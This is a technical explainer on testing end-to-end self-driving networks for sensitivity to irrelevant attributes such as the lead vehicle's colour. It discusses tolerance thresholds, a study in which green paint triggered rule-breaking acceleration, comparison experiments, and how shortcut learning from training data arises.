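# Driving models that react to irrelevant properties of the vehicle ahead, such as its colour

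## What does it mean for a driving model to depend on something irrelevant?

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering, acceleration or a planned path. It should respond to where the vehicle ahead is and what that vehicle is doing. In ordinary traffic, the vehicle's colour should make no difference, and researchers have begun to check whether it does.

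Suppose a driving model controls a car in slow city traffic, eight metres behind a white hatchback moving at the same speed. The model outputs an acceleration of zero. Someone then edits the camera image to make the hatchback green, changes nothing else, and runs the model again. The output is now 0.3 metres per second squared, which would speed the car up slightly, even though the traffic is the same.

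These numbers are invented, but *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in which repainting the lead vehicle (the vehicle directly ahead in the same lane) could make a network break a rule against accelerating at close range.

### From camera image to driving command

The best-known early model of this kind came from the chip maker NVIDIA, which later named it PilotNet. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) collected about 72 hours of human driving and used it to train a small network with about 250,000 adjustable parameters. The network takes a single frame from one forward-facing camera and outputs 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. The output is zero for driving straight ahead, negative for turning left and positive for turning right. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the mean squared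 error between this output and the human driver's steering at that moment, without explicitly teaching the network what a lane or a car is.

PilotNet could not have produced the acceleration in the opening scene, because it had no output for acceleration. In the first road tests, the car's adaptive cruise control set the speed (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, 2020), so repainting the vehicle ahead could have changed only the steering. Other cars do affect that steering. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) mapped the image regions that most influenced the output and found the bases of cars among them. By 2020 the team had PilotNet output a path instead of a steering value, and trained it on points one metre apart. Because those points are spaced by distance, they specify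 where the car goes but not how fast.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) is a current example. It has 34 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 115,000 hours of driving video. Its inputs are four recent frames from each of six cameras, some text, and a record of the car's own recent motion. It outputs 64 future positions for the car, one for every tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds, and can add a written chain of reasoning. The spacing between positions sets the speed, so an edit to the lead vehicle could now alter steering, braking or both. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes a system with similar control that consumers already use, Tesla's FSD Supervised, as an end-to-end mode that handles steering, acceleration and braking while a human driver supervises.

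Research models are often much smaller. The networks in *AutoMT* (2025) predict only a steering angle and a speed. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built a planner that uses one front camera, four seconds of past motion and a route instruction (left, right or straight). It generates 50 candidate sequences of acceleration and turning rate, rolls each one forward into a five-second path, and picks the path with the best score. In a design like this, if an edit to the image shifts the scores only slightly, but enough to reorder the top two, the output jumps from one path to another.

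The older, more conventional design is modular, with separate pieces of software to detect objects, plan and control the car. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) explains that the detector commonly reduces each moving object to a three-dimensional box, and that later modules cannot recover anything the box leaves out. The box leaves out colour, so the planner would receive the same box for a white hatchback and an otherwise identical green one, and would give the same command, unless the colour had caused the detector to miss the car or put the box a metre too far away. That would be a perception error, which needs a different test from a change in steering or acceleration.

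A planner that receives only object locations can miss useful information. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a hidden car at night whose headlights reflect off other objects. An end-to-end model can learn to use the reflection, but a planner given only locations cannot. The end-to-end model also receives the paint colour of the car ahead, so it can learn to react to that too. Both designs are still in use. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) covers an end-to-end camera network modelled on PilotNet's first version and a modular system that relies on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and does not record colour.

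### How much change counts as sensitivity

An irrelevant attribute is a property of an object, such as paint colour, that should not change the correct driving action in the situation considered. Attribute sensitivity is a change in the model's output caused by changing one attribute while all else stays fixed. Write N for the model, x for an image, and D(x, f) for the same image after an edit to attribute f. A model with no sensitivity to f satisfies

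N(x) = N(D(x, f))

for every image x in the situations considered. Mozumder and colleagues state the condition in this form for a whole set of attributes. The original x is the seed image. A paired edit is two images of one scene that differ only in the attribute under test, here the white hatchback and the green one. The equation takes for granted that D alters the paint and nothing else, which is a lot to ask of image-editing software; Gagvani and colleagues list imperfect edits among the limitations of their own paired tests. One control for this is a null edit, which passes through the same editing process but leaves the attribute unchanged.

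Software testers call a condition like this a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. Such rules help when nobody can state the right answer. *DeepRoad* (2018) illustrates this with the sine function: one can check that sin(−x) = −sin(x) without knowing the value of either side. A similar rule for driving is that mirroring a picture of an empty road should flip the sign of the steering. Repainting the vehicle ahead is the simplest case, because the output should not change. Nobody can name the single correct acceleration for a photograph of a street, but one can still check that the model gives the same acceleration for the white and green versions.

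Exact equality is too strict for outputs that vary continuously, because almost any edit will move some decimal place. The workable version allows a tolerance ε:

|N(x) − N(D(x, f))| ≤ ε

If the model outputs a planned path, the difference between two outputs is the distance between the paths. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) sets one threshold for paths and another for detected objects.

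How to choose ε is less obvious. *DeepTest* (2017), an early study of steering networks under altered weather, lighting and blur, allows the squared error on an altered image to be at most λ times the network's mean squared error on the original images, where the tester picks λ. This rule compares the output with a reference steering angle, not with the output on the seed image, so it measures accuracy on edited images and only indirectly measures sensitivity to the edits.

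It also works badly for acceleration. In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) trained a network with both outputs and reported mean squared errors of 0.010 for steering and 0.331 for acceleration, each in its own units. With λ set to 1, the permitted deviation is the square root of the mean squared error, so a less accurate model is allowed to deviate more. The limit is 0.10 for steering and about 0.58 for acceleration, so the jump of 0.3 in acceleration behind the green hatchback would pass.

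The alternative is to set thresholds by their consequences. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026), from a neighbouring field, sorts deviations into minor, small, moderate and large, counts only moderate and large ones as violations, and leaves the boundaries to domain experts. For a car, steering and acceleration need separate judgements, both because their scales differ and because a property can matter to one and not the other. One relation in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) requires the steering to stay the same when an obstacle's speed changes, but that requirement would not make sense for braking, which should depend on the obstacle's speed.

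### Sensitivity, rule violation and shortcut

People tend to confuse three claims about the green hatchback, each of which needs its own evidence: that the output changed, that the model broke a driving rule, and that the model has learned a shortcut.

In *RBT4DNN*, every rule has a precondition (the situation it applies to) and a postcondition (what the model must then do). Under one rule, if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front, and in the same lane, the model must not accelerate (produce an acceleration output above zero). The rule is based on Virginia's law against following too closely but is deliberately laxer. Ten metres is shorter than the gap the law would require, and the rule forbids accelerating but doesn't require braking, so any model that breaks the rule also breaks the law.

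At eight metres, going from 0 to 0.3 breaks this rule. If green paint had instead moved the output from 0 to −0.4, the change would be bigger but the rule would still hold. The car would brake for no reason, which might annoy or endanger whoever is behind, but it would not accelerate towards the hatchback. If the output had been 0.3 for both the white car and the green one, the model would break the rule both times, and colour would not be the cause. When Mozumder and colleagues ran their 2025 network on generated images of close lead vehicles, without any repainting, it broke the rule on more than one image in ten.

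Their 2026 paper joins the two ideas in one condition. With P for the precondition and Q for the postcondition:

(P(x) ⇒ Q(N(x))) ⇒ (P(D(x, f)) ⇒ Q(N(D(x, f))))

The condition requires a model that obeys the rule on the seed image to obey it on the edited one too. A model that brakes needlessly behind the green car satisfies this condition, and so does one that accelerates behind both cars, because the condition detects only rule-breaking that appears with the edit.

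A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation, meaning a statistical link in the training data that does not reflect what makes an action correct. The rule works on the training data and fails when the link breaks. Calling a reaction a shortcut is therefore a claim about why the output changed, and the hatchback that produced an acceleration of 0.3 does not establish that claim. The training images may have included hardly any green cars, so that the network's output for them is erratic even though nothing in the data links green to speeding up. Or the editing software may have smudged the shadow under the bumper, so that the output changed because of the shadow and not the colour. A model with a real colour shortcut can also pass the white-to-green test if the link it learned concerns red.

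In 2019, the PilotNet team found that their network had learned a shortcut, though one unrelated to vehicle colour. Its scores in their simulator kept rising while its driving on real roads became less stable. The simulator replayed recorded video and warped each frame to mimic a slightly different camera position, which distorted anything that stood above the ground. The training images contained the same distortions, and the network had learned to use them to steer.

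To measure the effect, Bojarski and colleagues recorded one stretch of New Jersey's Garden State Parkway twice, with the human driver near the left edge of the lane and then near the right edge, and replayed both recordings to the network. A network that steers by the road should hold the same lane position both times. Theirs often shifted towards the human driver's side, by more than half the human's offset. When they trained it instead on lane centres marked by hand, the shift fell below 5 per cent of that offset. They had therefore identified a cue, found its source in the training data, and tested the network where the cue no longer indicated the right lane position. A model's reaction to a repainted hatchback identifies, at most, a candidate cue.

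That simulator was used for closed-loop testing, in which the model's outputs move the car and so change the images the model receives next. Open-loop testing scores outputs on recorded images. The hatchback test and all the paired edits of Gagvani and colleagues are open-loop, which makes it hard to judge how dangerous the model's reactions would be on the road. If the model held its extra 0.3 metres per second squared for two seconds, the gap would shrink by 60 centimetres. The hatchback would then fill more of the image, and the model might or might not brake in response.

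### Which attributes are at issue

Paint colour is the clearest example of an irrelevant property. Other candidates are body type (saloon, van, truck), livery (a company's colours and lettering), and pictures or reflections on the rear, such as a life-size cyclist printed on a delivery van's doors or a following car's headlights reflected in the back of a polished tanker. But the same bodywork also carries brake lights, indicators and emergency markings, which the model must not ignore and which often stand out mainly by their colour. A model that disregarded colour altogether would therefore drive worse. When Gagvani and colleagues edited a green traffic light to red and held every other input fixed, the planned path correctly changed from driving on to a full stop.

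All of these are ordinary variation in the colours and shapes found in traffic, not patterns that an attacker designs. *ColorFool* (2019), by contrast, picks colours for parts of an image to mislead a classifier, so its success rate doesn't indicate how a model handles green cars in everyday driving.

Relevance also depends on the rule in force. Mozumder and colleagues give the example of a rule against passing a stopped school bus. If the bus is edited into a saloon, the rule no longer applies, so a change in the model's output is not an error. Under the ten-metre rule, the same edit should make no difference. Mozumder and colleagues therefore have domain experts specify which attributes may vary freely under each rule, but experts will not always agree.

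## Do driving models change their output when the vehicle ahead is repainted?

At least one driving model changes its output when the vehicle ahead is repainted. Mozumder and colleagues tested a network on the rule against accelerating within ten metres of the vehicle ahead. In thousands of images, they edited that vehicle's colour and body type, which they treated as irrelevant to the rule. Recolouring the vehicle green made the network break the rule 39.7 per cent of the time. This result, from August 2026, covers only acceleration, and nobody appears to have published the same test for steering. An older experiment on networks that label images found that recolouring cars made almost no difference.

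### The network and its seed images

The network under test is a ResNet34, a common image-recognition design with 34 layers and about 21 million parameters, and it takes one camera image at a time. Mozumder and colleagues had built it for *RBT4DNN* by adding an acceleration output to an existing network that predicted only steering. Its early training used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but all its driving data came from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

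The seed images came from an image generator fine-tuned on simulator frames, a method that *RBT4DNN* introduced for testing a network against a written rule. A program labels every simulator frame with short phrases about distance, direction and lane, using a scene graph (a record of the objects in the frame and their positions relative to the camera car). It keeps the frames whose labels satisfy the rule's precondition. Mozumder and colleagues used those frames to fine-tune FLUX.1-dev, a generator with 12 billion parameters, then prompted it with the precondition in words to generate as many new street scenes as they wanted. They could not use FLUX without fine-tuning because it drew cars coming towards the camera and changed the camera's height.

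In ten combinations of rule and image generator, more than a tenth of the images led to failures. Several of the researchers inspected 30 random failing images for each combination and judged all of them realistic, but some images did not match the distance specified in the rule. One rule requires the car to accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within ten metres ahead, yet all 30 failures inspected for that rule showed a vehicle within ten metres. The researchers suspected that the generator had not learned the distance precisely, and noted that people also struggle to tell 9.5 metres from 10.5. The rule against accelerating depends on the same distance, so some of its seed images may show a vehicle slightly too far away for the rule to apply.

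*SEFAR* started from 100 generated images that met the precondition and for which the network's output satisfied the rule, so every failure after an edit is a change from satisfying the rule to breaking it.

### How the search arrived at green and teal

The search works down a tree of attributes that a domain expert writes in advance, and it is not set to look for green in particular. At the top is the vehicle in front, which divides into type and colour. A vehicle can have only one type (truck, bus or sedan) but more than one colour (black, green or blue). Each level also has an open slot for attributes that the expert did not think of.

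In the first round, an image-editing model makes ten versions of each seed image, replacing the vehicle in front and leaving the rest of the scene alone. The search runs the network on all of them and keeps the failures, which are the versions on which the network accelerates. A vision-language model (a network that takes images and text and replies in text) then compares each failing image with its seed and lists which attributes in the tree changed and what else changed.

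The answers vary in wording, so another network converts each phrase into a list of 768 numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. A clustering algorithm then groups the phrases, putting "Blue" and "Dark Blue" together. The largest groups determine the edits in the next round.

The first round identified both colour and type, so the second round changed only the colour in some images and only the type in others. The colour edits led the search to blue, green and teal, and the type edits led it to trucks. Teal was not in the expert's tree, but the search added it as a new branch after it came up through the open question. The last round tested specific attributes one at a time, for example by painting every lead vehicle green.

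That last round matters because the groups count only failures. If the editing model mostly produces blue cars when prompted to change a car's colour, blue will be common among the failures even if it does little harm. Something like this may have happened in the example that Mozumder and colleagues give, where the blue group covered 69 per cent of the image pairs, but in direct tests blue led to failures less than a third as often as green. They give no separate failure rate for teal, but it was presumably lower than the rates for green, blue and truck, which they list as the highest. The discovery of teal shows that the search can go beyond the expert's list, but is weak evidence that teal itself has much effect.

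### The failure rates

Each edit produced 1,000 test images, ten from each seed.

| Edit | Images on which the network broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Lead vehicle painted green | 39.7% |
| Lead vehicle turned into a green truck | 25.5% |
| Lead vehicle painted blue | 11.3% |
| Lead vehicle turned into a truck | 10.5% |
| Background changed | 0% |

Changes to the background (bottom row) never pushed this network's acceleration above zero, which makes it less likely that the editing process alone explains the effect. They don't rule it out, because background edits may leave the pixels of the lead vehicle almost untouched.

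The 1,000 images for each edit come from 100 seeds, with ten images per seed, so they are not independent trials. The 397 failures for green could in principle come from just 40 seeds. In the worst case, all ten versions of a seed pass or fail together, and the sample is equivalent to only 100 independent images. The 95 per cent interval for green would then run from about 30 to 49 per cent. The intervals for blue and for trucks would both run from roughly 5 to 17 per cent. Neither would overlap with the interval for green, but they would be too wide to show whether blue or trucks had the higher failure rate.

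An edit can also spoil a test by moving the vehicle further away or into another lane, so that the rule no longer applies. Mozumder and colleagues therefore ran classifiers over the edited images to check that the rule's precondition still held. On the driving data, 91.3 per cent of images passed, averaged over several rules and kinds of edit. The classifiers are about 94.5 per cent accurate. They rejected the most images for background edits under the green-light rule, but when the researchers looked at samples of those images, the precondition seemed to hold.

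Suppose, pessimistically, that 8.7 per cent of the green images fell outside the rule and that all of them counted as failures. Removing them would leave 310 failures in 913 images, or 34 per cent. The same correction would lower the failure rate to about 3 per cent for blue and 2 per cent for trucks. Bad test images could therefore explain most of the blue and truck failures, but not most of the green ones. Mozumder and colleagues write that changes to blue, green and teal "consistently" led to failures, which is too strong for blue even without this correction, since the network passed almost nine in ten blue images.

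The green truck is harder to interpret. If green paint and a truck's shape each increased the acceleration separately, a green truck should have been the worst case, but it fell between the two. The effect of green therefore seems to depend on the type of vehicle. Most of the other colours and types in the search must have caused few failures, because the average pass rate was 89.2 per cent even with green included.

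All these figures count passes and failures, so they do not measure how hard the car would have accelerated. Many failures could be smaller than the network's typical acceleration error of about 0.58, or much larger. No other group appears to have repeated the test on this network or a bigger one.

### Recolouring cars for networks that label images

Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022), in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, recoloured cars four years earlier and got a very different result. They used Cityscapes, a set of real street photographs in which people have labelled every pixel as road, car, person and so on, to test five segmentation networks, which predict those labels. The networks date from 2018 to 2021 and were among the highest-scoring on the Cityscapes benchmark that had public code.

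The researchers made 150,000 edited images from about 3,400 photographs. They added a car to a third of the images, added a person to another third, and changed the colour of one car in the remaining 50,000 by shifting its hue. A recoloured car is still a car, so the correct labels stay the same. They counted an inconsistency only when an edit lowered a network's share of correctly labelled pixels by at least one percentage point, because almost every edit changes the network's labels for a few pixels along the edges of objects.

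Woodlief and colleagues found 1,210 inconsistencies, of which 877 came from added cars, 280 from added people and only 53 from recoloured cars. Each of the five networks processed all 50,000 recoloured images, so recolouring caused 53 failures in 250,000 runs, or about 0.02 per cent. Recolouring a car changes as many pixels as adding that car to another picture, yet adding cars caused 16 times as many inconsistencies. They concluded that the networks are robust to car colour.

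Some of the 53 may not be genuine. The three authors inspected images behind inconsistencies of all kinds and rejected 11 to 43 per cent of the milder cases as unrealistic, depending on the network, and often half or more of the severe ones.

The outputs of the two networks are too different for the figures of 0.02 per cent and 39.7 per cent to show that the driving network is two thousand times more sensitive to paint. A segmentation network only has to identify which pixels belong to a car. It can label a green car correctly while its inner layers still carry information about the car's colour, and a later layer that computed an acceleration from them could use that information. The labels also do not record distance, so a system that uses the segmentation network could place the green car a metre too far away even if every pixel were labelled correctly, and the segmentation score would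 not change.

The score also hides errors on small cars, because it covers the whole image. Woodlief and colleagues note that the bonnet of the camera car takes up roughly 4.3 per cent of each picture. A car less than a quarter of that size could lose its label completely without lowering the score by one point. The lead vehicle at eight metres would be big enough to affect the score noticeably, but the edit could be made to any car, including parked and distant ones. In the driving test, the edited vehicle is always the one close ahead, and even a tiny change in the output counts if it crosses zero.

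So both results can be right. They suggest that good segmentation networks seldom miss a large car because of its colour. They don't show whether or how the colour affects an end-to-end model's output once the model has detected the car.

### Swapped colours on a real car

A programming mistake produced some evidence about colour and steering on a real road. In *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving* (2022), Tampuu, Aidla and colleagues trained a slightly modified PilotNet on about 460 kilometres of human driving, mostly on gravel rally roads in Estonia. In closed-loop tests, the network then steered a Lexus along a 4.3-kilometre stretch in both directions, at 80 per cent of the speed a human had driven there. A safety driver was ready to take the wheel.

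In the November 2021 session, a missing parameter in the code swapped the red and blue channels of the camera image, so a red car would have reached the network as a blue one. The team excluded those results from its main comparison and drove again with correct colours in May 2022. An appendix gives the average distance between interventions by the safety driver for both sessions.

| Camera model | Red and blue swapped, November 2021 | Correct colours, May 2022 |
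|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 665 m | 4,232 m |
| Version 2 | 744 m | 2,091 m |
| Version 3 | 685 m | 1,199 m |
| Trained partly on the test road | 1,186 m | 2,830 m |

All four models could still drive with the wrong colours, but they needed intervention 1.7 to 6.4 times as often. These figures are rough. Versions 1 to 3 are repeated trainings of one design, and with correct colours they needed only two, four and seven interventions, so one or two more would change the right-hand column substantially.

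The season changed along with the colours. The channel swap did not affect models that steered by lidar, so they might have shown how much the season mattered. But the lidar had moved to a new position on the roof before the May session, and those models did badly for that reason. Tampuu and colleagues warn that the conditions were not similar. They also found that shifting the cropped input one pixel to one side visibly biased the steering. The network may therefore have coped badly with the swap because it copes badly with any unfamiliar input, not because it makes particular use of colour.

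The test provides little evidence about the vehicle ahead. Swapping red and blue altered the whole image, the roads had very little traffic, and the safety driver took over for every oncoming car, which the team did not count. The swap also leaves pure greens and greys unchanged, so it could hardly have reproduced the effect of green paint.

### Steering and a repainted vehicle

Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2023), in *Deeper Notions of Correctness in Image-Based DNNs*, state that the steering angle should stay the same whatever the colour of a vehicle. Their experiment, however, tested a network that classifies faces by gender. They marked out the face or the hair in each picture, allowed its tint to vary, and ran three search algorithms to find a tint that changed the classification. The searches succeeded for 437 of 8,417 pictures with skin colour (5.2 per cent) and for 502 with hair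 colour (6.0 per cent). The same searches could be run on a steering network by varying the colour of a car's bodywork. Toledo and colleagues proposed this kind of check for driving but did not carry it out. It would be a harsher test than a fixed coat of green, because the searches look for a colour that changes the output.

*SEFAR* came close to testing this. Its network has a steering output, and one of the paper's rules forbids steering left when a vehicle is within seven metres in the lane to the left. The attribute tree includes a colour branch for that vehicle. But Mozumder and colleagues used only background edits for the steering rules, so we can't tell from the experiment whether repainting that vehicle, or the one ahead, would change the steering output.

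The background edits show that this network's steering is easy to disturb. With general changes to the scenery, it broke that rule on 85.6 per cent of images, and broke a rule against steering left from the leftmost lane on 90.3 per cent. More specific edits, such as changing only the natural surroundings, caused far fewer failures. The network never broke the two matching rules against steering right. A slight leftward drift on edited images would produce this pattern, since any leftward angle, however small, counts as steering left. If that is the cause, a future test of paint and steering on this network would need to report how much the angle changed, because drift alone could raise the count of broken rules and be mistaken for an effect of colour.

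Some steering tests change something other than the colour of the vehicle ahead. For example, *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* includes relations that require steering to stay the same when an obstacle changes size or more vehicles join the scene.

### Newer models that also produce text

Vision-language-action models take camera images and text and produce written reasoning and a planned path. Several tests from 2026 change the scene shown to these models or prompt them with a hypothetical change to it, but none appears to recolour a vehicle.

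*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a test in which the tester finds the object that the model's explanation gives as the reason for a manoeuvre and erases it from the image. The tester then runs the model again and measures how far the planned path moves, relative to how far it moves when the camera image is blank. A repainting test could use the same scale, because a shift of 20 centimetres means much more in a model whose path moves only half a metre when the image is blank.

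*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten driving models of this type and three general-purpose models on which objects matter in a scene. It sorted visible objects into those that affect the car's motion now, those that could affect it within half a second, and distractors with no plausible influence, such as a car parked on the far shoulder. Nearly half of the 7,285 questions concern distractors, and some of these ask whether removing one would change what the car does. The best model answered 70.6 per cent of all questions correctly, and four of the thirteen did worse than chance.

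This is evidence that such models are poor at telling relevant objects from irrelevant ones, but the benchmark classifies whole objects, not properties such as paint colour. A vehicle eight metres ahead should affect the car's motion and its colour should not, so a model could classify every object correctly and still react to a green vehicle differently. Asking the model about colour would not reliably show whether colour affects its driving, because Chembu and colleagues found no correlation across models between correct answers and correct paths. When a question described a changed scene, the planned paths tended either to change too much or to stay the same.

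Repainting the vehicle ahead may have a smaller effect on models with more inputs. *SEFAR*'s network takes only an image as input, and a single image does not show whether the vehicle ahead is pulling away. When Gagvani and colleagues combined 9,000 images with different routes and motion histories, the image alone accounted for 14.3 per cent of the variation in their planner's internal features, and its interactions with the other two inputs accounted for another 18.5 per cent. The rest came from the route and past motion, which repainting does not change. But these figures are averages over many scenes, and the team's paired edits changed traffic lights, stop signs and pedestrians, not the colour of cars.

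Toledo and colleagues cite a fatal crash involving a light-coloured truck, and Woodlief and colleagues cite a US investigation, opened in 2021, into almost a dozen crashes in which Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles with their lights flashing. Neither case establishes that paint changed a driving command. A pale truck can be hard to make out against a bright sky, so the first crash may have been a failure to detect the vehicle. A parked fire engine differs from ordinary traffic in its lights, markings and position on the road, and because it is stationary. To attribute a crash to colour, investigators would need to rerun the recorded camera images through the same version of the software with the vehicle's colour changed.

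## Why would a model learn to use the colour of a car?

Training adjusts a driving model to match a recorded driver's actions more closely, but gives it no information about why the driver sped up or slowed down. If the colour of the car ahead helps even slightly to predict those actions, using it lowers the model's error, so training gives colour some weight.

### A worked example

Suppose the correct action g is either +1 (speed up) or −1 (slow down), each half the time. The model has two inputs. The first, v, is its view of the traffic, which equals g plus random noise with variance 1. The second, c, is the colour of the vehicle ahead, which is +1 for green and −1 for white. The colour doesn't affect what the driver should do, but in the training data c equals g 80 per cent of the time.

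The model's output is a weighted sum, av + bc, and training picks the weights a and b that minimise the mean squared error. In the training data v² averages 2, c² averages 1 and vg averages 1. Both cg and vc average 0.6, because the colour agrees with g in 80 per cent of cases and disagrees in 20. The best weights therefore satisfy

2a + 0.6b = 1

0.6a + b = 0.6

which gives a ≈ 0.39 and b ≈ 0.37. Colour gets almost as much weight as the traffic. Without colour, the best the model could do is an error of 0.50, and with colour the error falls to 0.39.

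Repainting a white car green changes c from −1 to +1 and moves the output by 0.73, while the correct outputs for slowing down and speeding up differ by 2. About 45 per cent of the time, v lies between about −0.94 and 0.94, and the repainting also changes the output's sign. The model would then slow down behind the white car and speed up behind the green one, even though its view of the traffic is otherwise the same.

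A conventional test would not reveal the problem. Test images set aside from the same recordings have the same 80 per cent agreement, so the model that uses colour has an error of 0.39 on them too and looks better than a model that ignores colour. If it then drives somewhere that colour is independent of g, its error rises to 0.66, while the error of the model that ignores colour would stay at 0.50.

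More data of the same kind would not help, because these weights are already the exact solution for unlimited data, but a clearer view of the traffic would. If the noise had a variance of 0.1 instead of 1, the weight on colour would drop to 0.08 and repainting would change the output by only 0.16. The network in *SEFAR* receives only a single image, which gives it a poor view of the traffic, so other cues can do more to improve its predictions of acceleration.

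*CIVIL* (2025) uses a similar least-squares argument for robots that learn from demonstrations. If a cup always stands next to a bowl while a person teaches the robot to make coffee, the robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl.

### Where the link between colour and action could come from

Mozumder and colleagues do not report which paint colours appeared in their network's training data or how those cars moved. The explanation below of how colour and movement could become linked is therefore based on reasoning, and it applies to any driving dataset.

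The simplest source of a link between colour and action is a simulator with few vehicle models and few paint colours. *SEFAR*'s driving dataset has 10,885 images, all from one simulated town, and neighbouring frames in such recordings often show the same car doing the same thing. Suppose a set of recordings contains 40 separate stretches of following another car, ten paint colours each appear in four of them, and the driver is equally likely to be speeding up or slowing down in each stretch. There is a 74 per cent chance that at least one colour always appears with the same action. If each stretch lasts 200 frames, training then includes 800 images of, say, green cars, all paired with speeding up, but these come from only four independent events.

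On real roads, fleets painted a single colour could have a similar effect. A parcel company's brown vans stop often, so drivers behind them often slow down, and brown paint becomes a useful predictor of slowing down. The deliveries cause the slowing, but a model that has learned only the colour would also react to a brown family car, mostly by braking needlessly.

An image classifier can depend more on colour when a type of vehicle is usually the same colour. In *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) swapped the colour channels of test images for a network trained on ImageNet. Of the minivans that the network had labelled correctly, 83.3 per cent kept their label after the swap, compared with 8.3 per cent of school buses, which are mostly yellow. The samples were small (21 minivans and 42 school buses).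 The swap also recoloured the whole picture, but it did so for the minivans too, and most of them kept their label.

Recolouring cars made almost no difference to the segmentation networks that Woodlief and colleagues tested. In the networks' training images, cars of every colour are labelled "car", so colour does little to predict the label.

A driving model can also learn to react to a car's colour because it has to respond to the colours of brake lights and traffic lights. If it learns to respond to a colour without learning which object the colour has to be on, it may respond to the same colour in a car's paint.

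### Why colour may be easier to learn than shape

When several cues predict the answer equally well, networks rely on some more than others. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) trains networks on images of simple shapes on a black background, in which colour, shape, size and orientation all vary together. One class might contain only small red squares at one angle, and another only large blue ellipses at a different angle, so any one of the four cues is enough to classify every training image correctly. The paper then tests the trained networks on images that mix the cues, such as a small blue square, to find out which cue determines the answer.

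All three types of network, each trained from ten random starts, relied mainly on colour. For two of them, the answers matched the other cues no more often than chance. ResNet20, a smaller relative of the ResNet34 in *SEFAR*, also made some use of size, shape and orientation.

To explain the order, Scimeca and colleagues measured how many parameters a network needs to learn each cue on its own. Colour took about 1,200, size 4,600, shape 17,600 and orientation more than 273,000. They argue that far more parameter settings produce a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. To check this, they took networks that already used shape, disturbed their parameters and retrained them on the ambiguous images. The larger the disturbance, the more these networks switched to colour, whereas networks that had started with colour kept using it.

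It is unclear how far this applies to driving. In these images the only object is the coloured one, so a network can detect its colour without first finding it. In a street scene, a rule based on whether the vehicle ahead is green is more complicated than one based on how much green is in the picture, because the network has to pick out that vehicle. Size was also the second-easiest cue, and apparent size is one of the main signs of distance in a single image, so a network would not necessarily learn to use paint colour over distance. Each cue in the experiment was also a perfect predictor, which paint colour on a road would hardly ever be.

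### Causal confusion and the car's own motion

Imitation learning, in which a model copies recorded driving, has a further difficulty because the driver's actions change what the camera records next. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two models that learn to brake from the same recordings. One model's images include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, while the other's have the dashboard masked. The first model can predict the recorded braking very well from the light, but it drives badly on the road because the light comes on only after the car has started to brake. The model treats an effect of braking as its cause, an error researchers now usually call causal confusion.

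To produce the effect on purpose, de Haan and colleagues added the player's previous action to the inputs of several simple control tasks and video games. In Pong, they printed this action as a number on the screen. The network given the number predicted an expert's moves better in recordings it had not trained on, but it scored worse when it played.

They also cite Wang and colleagues' driving results from the video game GTA V. A model that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that did not. When the two models drove, however, the one given past positions covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had roughly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4), although the collision figures varied widely.

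Braking switches on the dashboard light, but nothing the camera car does changes the colour of the car ahead. A model that relied on colour would therefore not fail as soon as it took control. It could drive well for as long as the traffic kept the same mix of colours and behaviour, including in closed-loop tests in the simulator that produced its training data.

If a false link holds in every training environment, the data give no way to tell it from a true cause, as *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out. *CADET* therefore uses physics to flag objects that strongly influence a planner but are too far from the car's path to matter. On one planner, SparseDrive, relevant objects had on average 9.5 times as much influence as irrelevant ones, but in some frames the most influential irrelevant object moved the plan as much as a relevant one did. This check would not catch a reaction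 to the colour of a vehicle directly ahead, because that vehicle could always physically affect the car, and the check never flags objects that could.

The best-documented shortcut in driving models is relying on the car's own past motion. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network with no camera input. It received only 21 numbers, which described the car's recent path, speed and acceleration and a command to turn or go straight. On nuScenes, a widely used set of real driving recordings, its predicted path was on average 0.29 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, the best camera-based planner in the comparison. VAD had slightly fewer collisions, but the paper puts the difference at two or three cases out of 4,819.

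Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that 73.9 per cent of the nuScenes data is driving straight ahead, where carrying on as before is usually close to correct. They gave the driving model VAD blank images, and although it could no longer detect any objects, its average path error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they restored the images and halved VAD's speed input, the error rose to 3.19 metres.

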